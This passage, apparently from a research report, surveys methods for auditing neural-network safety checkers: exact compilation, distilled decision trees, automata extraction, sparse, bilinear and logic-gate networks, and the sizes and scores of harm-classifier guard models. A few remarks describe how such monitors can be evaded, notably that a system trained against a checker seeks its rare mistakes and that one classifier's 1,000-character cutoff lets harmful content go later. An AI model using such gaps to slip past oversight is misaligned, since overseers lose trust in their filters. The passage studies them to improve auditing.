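The diagram for 0 and 1 also showed that, for one image of a 0, the network answers "0" as long as three particular white pixels stay white, whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues changed the other pixels to draw a 1, and the network still answered "0". They conclude that it had not learned the conceptual difference between the digits, only which pixels best separate the training images. The diagram would give an auditor a complete guarantee over all inputs, and it would show that the network does not follow the intended rule.

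The diagram can also show that, for all inputs, most pixels in this network can change the output in only one direction. A dose checker needs the same kind of test to confirm that it never rejects a dose while accepting a larger one.

Compilation has limits even for a single neuron. The team trained neurons with 256 inputs to tell 0 from 1 and rounded their weights. Average accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision and around 97.8% with one. The compiled diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. A developer who wants a checker that compiles could therefore use coarse weights and lose little accuracy. But the developer would have to plan for this before training, because the method needs binary inputs and a type of neuron that an ordinary ReLU checker lacks.

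### Soft decision trees

If an exact conversion is too large, a developer can train a smaller model to imitate the network. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, did this for handwritten digits:

1. They trained a network that classified 99.21% of the test images correctly.
2. They set up a tree of depth 8, which has room for 255 tests and 256 leaves. Each test multiplies the pixels by learned weights (a filter) and turns the result into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.
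3. They trained all the tests and leaves together, using targets that combined the correct labels with the network's own probabilities. These carry more information than a label, such as that a particular 3 looks slightly like an 8.
4. For a new image, they took the answer from the leaf with the highest probability of being reached.

Distillation improved the tree, but the tree still performed much worse than the network. The table includes two other tasks, predicting the outcome of a Connect Four game from the board and recognising letters from simple measurements.

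| Task | Tree trained on labels only | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

These figures measure accuracy, the share of inputs on which the output matches the correct label. An auditor who wants to use the tree to understand the network also needs its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but we can bound it from their accuracy figures. On at least 99.21 − 96.76 = 2.45% of the digit images, the network is right and the tree is wrong. The two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most 3.24 + 0.79 = 4.03% of images. The fidelity is therefore between about 96% and 97.6%.

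Parts of the tree are easy to interpret. In a smaller, four-level version, one test near the bottom separates 3 from 8, and its filter covers the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Frosst and Hinton say that one can understand a classification by simply examining the filters along the path to the chosen leaf.

This explanation is incomplete, because the most probable leaf may not lie on the more probable branch at the top. Suppose the first test gives the right branch a probability of 0.6, and the next test there splits this evenly between two leaves, so each gets 0.3. If the left branch sends 90% of its 0.4 to one leaf, that leaf gets 0.36 and is the most probable. An auditor can follow the short path to a leaf for a single image, but confirming that the leaf is the most probable requires comparing it with the others. In the tree of depth 8, this can involve all 255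 filters, with about 200,000 weights.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one character at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one. A finite automaton does something similar with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and character. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. By the 1990s, researchers were extracting automata from networks by dividing the range of each number in the state into intervals. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found that this approach often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing within 1,000 seconds.

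Their own method builds on an algorithm from 1987 called L*, which can reconstruct an unknown automaton if it can find out whether particular strings are accepted and receives a counterexample whenever its proposal is wrong. Running the network answers the question about single strings. Finding counterexamples is harder, and the method does it as follows:

1. L* proposes an automaton that fits all the network's answers so far.
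2. The program builds a second, rough automaton by sorting the network's states into a few groups.
3. It compares the two automata until it finds a string on which they must differ, then runs the network on that string.
4. If the proposal was wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, the program splits one of its groups and tries again.
5. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

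Weiss and colleagues tested this on 54 networks they had trained on randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases recovered exactly the set of strings the network was supposed to accept. They stress that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either is equivalent to the network. In one case the method stopped too early and produced a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

The most useful result for auditing came from networks that seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. By the rule of three, 2,000 tests without a mistake only show that the error rate is below about 0.15% on strings drawn in the same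 way, so a network with a perfect test score can still make these errors.

In this case the method found the network's mistakes but didn't explain the network. The last automaton it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to represent. Even though the extraction failed, examples like "25.net" give an auditor enough reason to reject the checker.

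### From trained networks to Python code

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole process of turning a trained network into a readable program. Their system, MIPS, searches for a very small recurrent network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights with transformations that preserve the network's behaviour and rounds any weight that is very close to a whole number.

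MIPS next looks for whole numbers hidden in the network's state. Suppose a neuron takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the neuron may be storing those whole numbers. After decoding the states, MIPS can describe each step of the network with a table of inputs and outputs. It then searches for a short formula that fits the table and writes it as a Python program.

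MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers or reporting the sum of the last few numbers in a list. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but it missed 13 that MIPS solved. The team had already discarded tasks that its networks could not learn perfectly, so in each of MIPS's 30 failures, the network had a perfect test score but MIPS could not extract a correct program.

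For binary addition, MIPS recovered a program that uses the method children learn at school, with one variable for the digit to write down and another for the carry. The team proved with a verification tool that this program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still fail on numbers longer than those it was tested on.

Correct code can also be unreadable. Without the simplification step, the program for adding the last five numbers updated five variables with formulas full of constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With that step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

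The tasks MIPS failed on included checking balanced parentheses, which is what Redwood's checker does, finding the largest number so far, and deciding which number occurs most often. Some networks were so noisy that MIPS put a few wrong entries in its tables, and no simple formula fitted them. In the tasks about the most frequent number, the networks stored information as continuous quantities, but MIPS assumes a limited number of distinct states. Harm classifiers are probably more like the networks MIPS failed on than like the one for binary addition, because their training labels involve many matters of degree.

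### What high fidelity leaves open

Distilled models often come with a fidelity figure, but a high figure doesn't rule out disagreement with the network on rare, harmful inputs. A tree with 99.9% fidelity gives a different verdict from the network on 1,000 inputs in a million. If only 100 of those million inputs are harmful, the tree could differ from the network on all 100. An auditor who saw that the tree rejects them might then approve a network that accepts them.

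A rule that ignores its input can score even better. If 100 inputs in a million are harmful, a rule that accepts everything has 99.99% fidelity to a perfect checker. When Weiss and colleagues tried another extraction method on the email network, with up to 100 groups of states, it returned an automaton that rejected every string. Valid addresses are so rare among all possible strings that this automaton would agree with a correct checker on almost any random sample.

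Suppose an auditor wants to be sure that the tree and the network differ on at most one of the 100 harmful inputs. If overall fidelity is the only evidence, it must be at least 99.9999%, and showing that by random testing takes about three million inputs without a disagreement. Measuring fidelity on harmful inputs separately takes far fewer tests. If the two agree on 300 harmful examples, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they differ on less than about 1% of harmful inputs. This holds only for harmful inputs like the ones in the sample.

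The main objection to distillation is that the simplified model may not match the original on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They simplified one attention layer using common interpretability methods, then compared the simplified model with the original on familiar and unfamiliar strings.

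One simplification reduced the numbers that control attention from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplification let each position attend to only one other position. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better when the nesting was deeper than in training.

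A stand-in that does worse than the network on unfamiliar inputs may lead an auditor to reject a good checker. A stand-in that does better is more dangerous, because the auditor may conclude that the network handles cases on which it fails.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers that predict the next character of computer code. When they simplified attention heads one at a time in models trained on Java, the predictions matched the original model's less well on other programming languages than on Java. The largest differences came from one head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. For repeated words, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. The differences were smaller for predictions that depend on the immediate context, such as spaces and keywords.

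The objection may therefore be weaker for a harm classifier that mostly adds up clues from individual words and phrases, and stronger for one that has to follow a long argument. The experiments simplified parts of a network rather than training a separate tree, but a tree has the same weakness because it is trained to match the network only on a sample of inputs. Exact conversions, such as those by Aytekin and by Shi and colleagues, avoid the objection.

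### Replacing the network with its stand-in

A developer can also avoid the problem by discarding the network and using the distilled tree as the specification. Any difference between the two then stops mattering, and the only remaining question is whether the tree gives the verdicts people want. Frosst and Hinton intended their tree for this kind of use, keeping it as the final model and using the network only to train it.

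The distilled trees were less accurate than the networks. On the digits, the tree made about four times as many errors as the network, 324 per 10,000 images instead of 79. On the letters, the error rate rose from 4.1% to 19%. A checker that is wrong on 3% of inputs makes 30,000 mistakes per million, which could easily include all 100 harmful inputs. The developer could have the tree reject an output unless the chosen leaf gives a probability close to 1 that it is acceptable. This would prevent some dangerous mistakes but add needless rejections. For example, if the harmful inputs end up in leaves that also hold 5% of the harmless ones, rejecting everything in those leaves blocks about 50,000 good outputs per million.

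In return, an auditor can examine the specification itself. If the tree has 256 leaves, the auditor could go through every accepting leaf, look at the examples that reach it, and reject any input that falls into a leaf with too few examples to judge. Barceló and colleagues' results also favour trees, but only those that test one feature at a time, whereas each test in a soft tree combines all the inputs.

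Replacing a network with its distilled form works best when that form is perfect, as with MIPS's program for binary addition. But people already knew how to write that program, so they didn't need a neural specification for it. Developers train checkers for harder cases, and no experiment here produced a short, exact program for a concept that people could not already define. Michaud and colleagues hope that methods like theirs will discover new algorithms. Even then, someone would have to judge whether a new program for "harm" captures the right idea.

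With text classifiers, it is also harder to choose the inputs that a tree should test. Many text classifiers have a large network, the backbone, that turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small final classifier, the head, that uses those numbers to classify the text. Distilling only the head gives tests such as "0.3 times number 17 minus 1.2 times number 204 is above 0.5", which mean nothing to an auditor who doesn't know what the numbers represent. Aytekin describes the same limitation in earlier work that replaced only the last layer of an image classifier with a tree. Because a neural network still produced the features, the tree could help people judge whether a decision was good but could not give the complete reasoning behind it.

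## Networks trained to be readable

A tree distilled to explain a trained network can differ from it on exactly the inputs that matter. A developer who knows from the start that people will audit a checker can instead restrict the training so that the finished network is easier to read. Researchers have tried limiting each neuron to a few connections, using layers that apply the same formula to every input, and building the network from logic gates.

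### Rudin's argument and its limits

The best-known case for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explaining opaque models afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do society great harm, and that people should design interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive or false negative may be too many. It also questions whether such decisions ever require a black box. A checker's decisions are plausibly high-stakes too, because a system trained against it will tend to find its rare mistakes.

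The main objection to Rudin's argument is that it works best when the inputs are named features in a table. Two of her three fields of application are criminal justice and healthcare, where a model may use features such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. A judge or doctor can assess a rule about these features because they understand every term in it. Text does not come divided into such features, and a rule about the word "kill" would treat a threat like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Some safety filters first score a text on named concepts, but an opaque network usually produces those scores. Rudin also applies her argument to computer vision, so she does not limit it to tables, but people agree far more about what a picture shows than about which advice is harmful.

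### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a text-processing network readable without naming its features in advance. They trained small transformers, in which most weights were zero, to predict the next piece of Python code. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron has only a few connections, training is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

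The training differs from the usual kind in three ways:

1. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. A weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.
2. The share of surviving weights falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.
3. At most points in the network, only a quarter of the activity values may differ from zero.

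Such a network is still too big to read in full, so the team looked for circuits, the parts responsible for particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program gave every node (a single neuron or channel) a switch that, when off, froze the node's activity at its average over the training data. The program then adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to find the fewest nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

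The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. When the team removed only the circuit from the network, performance on the task collapsed.

### Three circuits read by hand

The team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

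Another circuit decides whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second turns the average into a yes or no. This resembles the proportions in Redwood's parenthesis checker, and its weakness is that an average depends on length. If a nested list opens two brackets in its first ten tokens (the words and symbols that the network reads), the average is 0.2. If it opens no more, the average falls to 0.05 by the fortieth token, below the 0.1 of a flat list that opens one bracket in ten tokens.

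Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would fool the network, and the lists fooled it even with all the pruned parts restored. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. For an auditor, this may be the most encouraging result in the field, because reading the mechanism led people to a type of input on which the network fails. The explanation of the parenthesis checker had given researchers only an idea of where to look for such inputs.

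The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines the variable, and later copies the type back. The team could describe this circuit only roughly.

All three descriptions cover only the chosen tasks. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's main components have 283, plus 1,217 through parts that the team left out of the circuit's description. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that people could find the string circuit without examples of the task, but think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit. Someone auditing a checker has to consider the other connections too, because they might lead the checker to approve a bad output.

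### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights leave most of that capacity unused. At a fixed total size, sparser models also make worse predictions. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both prediction and readability, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" and describes having to train a special model as a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

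The amount of computing needed for training hardly matters for a very small checker. Training the traffic-sign checker of Xie and colleagues takes so little that a developer could use 1,000 times as much. The amount matters more for a checker that needs a large language model to understand the text. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two, and only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving refusal or deception. In a first test, they changed the activity for "quotation mark type" in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark.

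Other researchers doubt that readable circuits require special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the behaviour of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with their neurons as with features extracted by separate tools.

### Small circuits that the network does not use

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, which replaces a node's activity with values from random inputs and is a harder test than freezing the node at its average. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but those circuits could misrepresent the network.

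One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word after a phrase such as "when Rita went home" was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No normal language model has learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task, choosing "she" or "he", took about ten nodes. The pruning program can therefore partly build a circuit for a task, instead of finding one, by selecting what to remove.

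Drori also examined sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always differ in gender, matching the gender of the first name works as well as choosing the opposite gender from the second. Drori pruned one model 100 times using only sentences where the genders differed, and 77 attempts reached the target loss. Drori then tested the circuits on sentences about two people of the same gender, where the second rule always fails. The full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

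An auditor could make the same mistake with a checker. If every harmful example used for pruning is also rude, the circuit might detect rudeness even though the full checker detects something else. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Pruning in the experiments set nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but Drori now thinks freezing might have given more faithful ones. One reader proposed removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, similar to Redwood's earlier suggestion that an adversary choose the swaps in causal scrubbing.

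### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. (Heimersheim was one of the winners of Casper's challenges.) They sampled nonzero weights from the layers of ordinary neurons and asked when each one matters:

1. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the network's predictions changed most.
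2. A language model proposed up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, such as "next to a verb of speech like *called* or *shouted*".
3. They restored the weight only where a function applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%.
4. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text. To rule out empty descriptions, a function could apply to no more than half of all positions.

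| Network | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first network comes from Gao and colleagues. Sparse training clearly helped, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have a reliable short description of when they matter. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best network still have no such description, and the descriptions that exist don't explain what a weight contributes to the output.

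### Layers with a single formula

A ReLU network is hard to analyse partly because each combination of on and off neurons has its own formula. A bilinear layer uses the same formula for every input, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of switching on or off. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used this property to analyse networks from their weights, without running them on any data.

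Multiplying two sums gives a weight for every pair of inputs. A standard procedure from linear algebra (eigendecomposition) rewrites these weights as a list of patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a strength λ:

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Here v · x measures how well the input x matches a pattern, and the sign of λ determines whether a match counts for or against the output. For example, a layer that multiplies two inputs x and y can be written as

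xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

The two terms cancel if only one input is present, and the output is 1 if both are 1, so the layer works like a logical "and". Pearce and colleagues found nearly this structure in a small language model. One feature turns on when a negation such as "not" occurs together with a negative sentiment, and it makes positive words more likely. The two strongest patterns approximate the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66.

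The method worked best on handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 patterns, but keeping only a handful barely changed the accuracy. The team also trained a bilinear network on the hidden rule from Casper's digit challenge. A single dominant pattern showed the picture of the "1" on which the rule depends. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which the winners had to analyse.

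By reading the patterns, the team also found a fault in a network trained without added noise. It had strong patterns at the edges of the image, where pixels are active in fewer than 1% of examples. The team could push the network towards a digit theyLchose by changing only those pixels, a weakness that ordinary test images would rarely reveal.

Bilinear layers make a language model only slightly worse at prediction. In a model with about 30 million parameters, they gave a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the type of layer common in current models, after training on the same amount of data. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished. In the largest test, researchers converted TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers. This raised its loss by about 0.05, which means it gave the correct next token roughly 5% less probability. They did not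 explain how the converted model works. The largest models whose features they analysed had 335 million parameters, and for those they needed a separate tool to find meaningful features from data.

Pearce and colleagues suggest that the formula could also support guarantees, but they do not derive any. The patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the squared matches cannot add up to more than the squared length of the input. If an auditor ignores every pattern with a strength below 0.01, the output for an input of length 3 changes by at most 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. For a checker with a single bilinear layer, this bound holds for every input of that length. With more layers, the errors can grow as they did in the compact proofs.

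### Networks of logic gates

A logic-gate network has no weights once training ends. Each gate receives two bits and applies one of the 16 possible logical operations, such as "and" or "A but not B". During training, each gate is a blend of all 16 operations that shifts towards the most useful one. The gates in the last layer form one block per class, and the network predicts the class whose block outputs the most 1s.

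The usual hard test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary image networks passed 90% accuracy in the mid-2010s. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), the first paper on such networks, reached 62.14% with 5.12 million gates. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 86.29% with 61 million. Small networks lose far more accuracy. *LILogic Net* (2025), which lets training choose the connections as well as the gates, got about 52% with 8,000 gates. Each gate is easy to understand, but a network of 8,000 is no easier to follow than the decision diagrams of Shi and colleagues.

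A solver can analyze networks of logic gates better than people can. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables about income, law students, credit and criminal justice. They then tried to prove a form of fairness, which requires that any two people who differ only in an attribute such as ethnicity get the same verdict if the network's confidence in either verdict is above a threshold. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the last layer, so 20 out of 25 would be 0.8.

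The solver has to consider two copies of the network at once, which Katz and colleagues could do only for small ReLU networks. Kresse and colleagues found a threshold for every network on four of the five tables. On the credit data, which had 16 features compared with seven to nine in the others, the solver exceeded the eight-hour limit for networks with more than 100 gates per layer. The proofs cover every possible pair of people, including combinations that no data set contains, but they do not rule out unequal treatment when the confidence is below the threshold. They also do not explain how the gates produce a decision.

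Rudin's argument is strongest for tables like these, and the proofs depend on the data being tabular. Kresse and colleagues could state the fairness rule as a formula because ethnicity is a column. To prove the same about a text classifier, someone would first have to define when two texts differ only in the ethnicity of the person they describe.

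## How large the classifiers that judge harm are

Classifiers that judge harm in text typically have tens of millions to tens of billions of parameters, while the AlgZoo network that ARC could not fully explain has 432. Most of these classifiers are guard models, which check whether a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response breaks a safety policy. Developers use guard models as filters, not as specifications, but anyone who needed a checker for harm would probably start from one. A guard model is usually a language model that takes a list of hazard categories and the text as input and generates a verdict. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives a range of 1 to 9 billion parameters for current guard models, though a few are larger.

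### Sizes and scores

Papers on guard models usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 texts are harmful, and a classifier flags 110 texts, including 90 of the harmful ones. Its precision is 82% and its recall is 90%, which gives an F1 of 86%, about the same as good guard models. A specification that used this classifier would accept the other 10 harmful texts.

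In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared their small guard model with six larger ones. They averaged F1 scores, in percent, over five benchmarks of prompts and four of responses. The last column shows one of the response benchmarks, XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
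| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 74.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 83.0 |

In its makers' tests, GLiGuard scores within 1.7 points of the best result on prompts and beats the two largest models on both averages. But its 0.3 billion parameters are still about 700,000 times 432. Reading them at one per second without a break would take a person nine and a half years.

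The parameter count slightly exaggerates how hard such a network is to understand, because part of the network is only a look-up table that gives each word or word fragment its first list of numbers. BERT-base, an older language model that many text classifiers build on, has 109 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 29,000 entries, according to *HatePrototypes* (2025). At 768 numbers per entry, the table accounts for about 22 million parameters, leaving 87 million for the calculation itself.

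Smaller filters exist, but they have narrower tasks or weaker results. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, mention a guard model that other researchers shrank from 7 billion parameters to 67 million, losing some safety but gaining speed. PromptGuard-2, with 86 million parameters, looks for instructions planted in a text to take control of the model reading it. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a classifier with 184 million parameters, reports that PromptGuard-2 wrongly flags 96% of the harmless tasks in one benchmark. That figure comes from a competitor, but Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a false alarm rate of 95% for the first version of PromptGuard on different data. Semalith's makers also disclose that it cuts off everything after the first 1,000 characters, so a system trained to satisfy it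 could put the harmful part later.

The smallest classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested are not neural networks. The simplest counts words and word pairs, multiplies each of about 15,000 features by a learned weight, and adds up the results. A person could read all the weights in just over four hours at one per second.

### A small head on a large backbone

Two recent designs appear to need hundreds of times fewer parameters than ordinary guard models. Khatri and colleagues give the prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, and take the 4,096 numbers that its final layer computes at the last word or word fragment. A separate six-layer network, the probe, uses these numbers to classify the prompt as harmful or not. Khatri and colleagues report that the probe has 12.6 million parameters, although the layers they list add up to about 13.9 million. The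 probe's F1 is 82.7 on one benchmark, where WildGuard scores 84.4, and 83.5 on another, where WildGuard scores 81.9. The probe scores 99.1 on a third benchmark, from which the team left out disguised requests.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a similar detector called SIREN, which reads every layer of the backbone:

1. They run a text through the backbone, whose parameters stay fixed, and average each internal feature over the whole text.
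2. For each layer, they train a linear classifier of harm with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep the features with the largest weights.
3. They give more weight to features from layers whose classifiers did well, and train a small network on all the features together.

With a backbone of 4 billion parameters, SIREN trains only 14 million, over 250 times fewer than a guard model made by retraining the whole backbone. Its F1 averages 86.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4 for that guard model. Part of the lead may come from SIREN having trained on the training portions of those benchmarks, but it also did better on a benchmark it had not trained on. With a backbone of 1 billion parameters, SIREN reached an F1 of 84.0 using only 571 of the 32,706 features.

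Neither head can judge a text without its backbone. The complete checker of Khatri and colleagues has more than 8 billion parameters, more than WildGuard, and the head is about 0.16% of the total. Jiao and colleagues attribute SIREN's success to the backbone. They speculate that a language model learns general concepts of harm from its enormous training data and that SIREN only has to extract them. An auditor who read only the head would not examine how the backbone recognises harm.

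Understanding the head can reveal little about what the checker does. Suppose a head takes a single number z from the backbone and accepts the text if z is below 0.5. Anyone can understand this head completely, but it is the same whether z measures how much a text would help someone plan a murder or the share of violent words in the text. In the first case the checker may be useful. In the second it accepts calm instructions for poisoning a relative and rejects a war novel.

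The same problem affects formal guarantees, which *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) seeks for classifiers that put a classification head on a larger network. A solver might prove that the head rejects every list of numbers in a certain region, but the auditor would also have to know which texts the backbone maps to that region. The auditor could combine the proof with tests of the backbone, but any conclusion about texts would then be no stronger than the tests.

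### Size against data

The comparison of guard models gives little evidence that judging harm takes an especially large network. GLiGuard and WildGuard are the most informative pair, because GLiGuard was trained on the data released with WildGuard, with only labels for the types of harm and attack added. WildGuard is 23 times larger, but their average scores differ by only 0.3 points on both prompts and responses. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that data quality, training and specialisation matter more than scale alone.

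Hate-speech classifiers provide more direct evidence that training data matters. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained models on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. One test, HateCheck, consists of examples written to expose particular weaknesses, such as mishandling negation or replies that condemn hate speech. A model with 24 billion parameters scored 0.965 on HateCheck after training on one dataset but only 0.524 after training on another.

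Some low scores reflect different definitions of harm. LlamaGuard-3-1B had an F1 of zero when Majhi and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. They don't consider this a failure of the model, because its 14 categories of harmful content don't include such tricks and the prompts' wording is often harmless in itself.

The labels also limit how well any model can score. Zaratiana and colleagues read a sample of GLiGuard's apparent errors and judged that a substantial share came from ambiguous or doubtful labels. For example, a request for help finding a hit man was labelled safe, and a request for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, was labelled unsafe. A larger network could match these labels only by learning the annotators' mistakes.

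On a set of toxic comments, Majhi and colleagues found almost the same F1 for a model that counts words and short letter sequences (0.603) and a model with 2 billion parameters (0.600). But the counting model missed half of the toxic comments, while the larger one missed 7% and raised many false alarms. The larger model's errors are much safer for a checker. Some of this difference in errors may come from the models' thresholds, which a developer could change.

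### Cases that turn on context

Small models have more trouble when the meaning of a text depends on its context. GLiGuard scores 20 points below WildGuard on XSTest, and their averages match partly because GLiGuard leads by 20 points on another benchmark. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard sometimes reacts to individual words. It classified "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as a non-violent crime. It also missed a harmful request presented as work on a cyberpunk novel in which a programmer discovers a security flaw. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since PolyGuard has 7 billion parameters and scores even lower than GLiGuard on XSTest.

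Girón and colleagues' results show a larger gap. For models trained directly on one dataset, the table gives the AUC on new examples from that dataset, then the AUC on HateCheck.

| Model | Parameters | Same dataset | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.109 billion | 0.869 | 0.663 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.908 | 0.951 |
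| Mistral | 24 billion | 0.912 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.913 | 0.906 |

On familiar data, BERT is only slightly worse than models up to 250 times its size. On HateCheck, however, it ranks a hateful text below a harmless one about a third of the time, compared with less than 4% for the best model. The models also differ in design and in how much text they were pretrained on, so size may not fully explain the gap. BERT's age probably isn't the main reason, since ModernBERT, a much newer small model of the same type, scored only 0.714.

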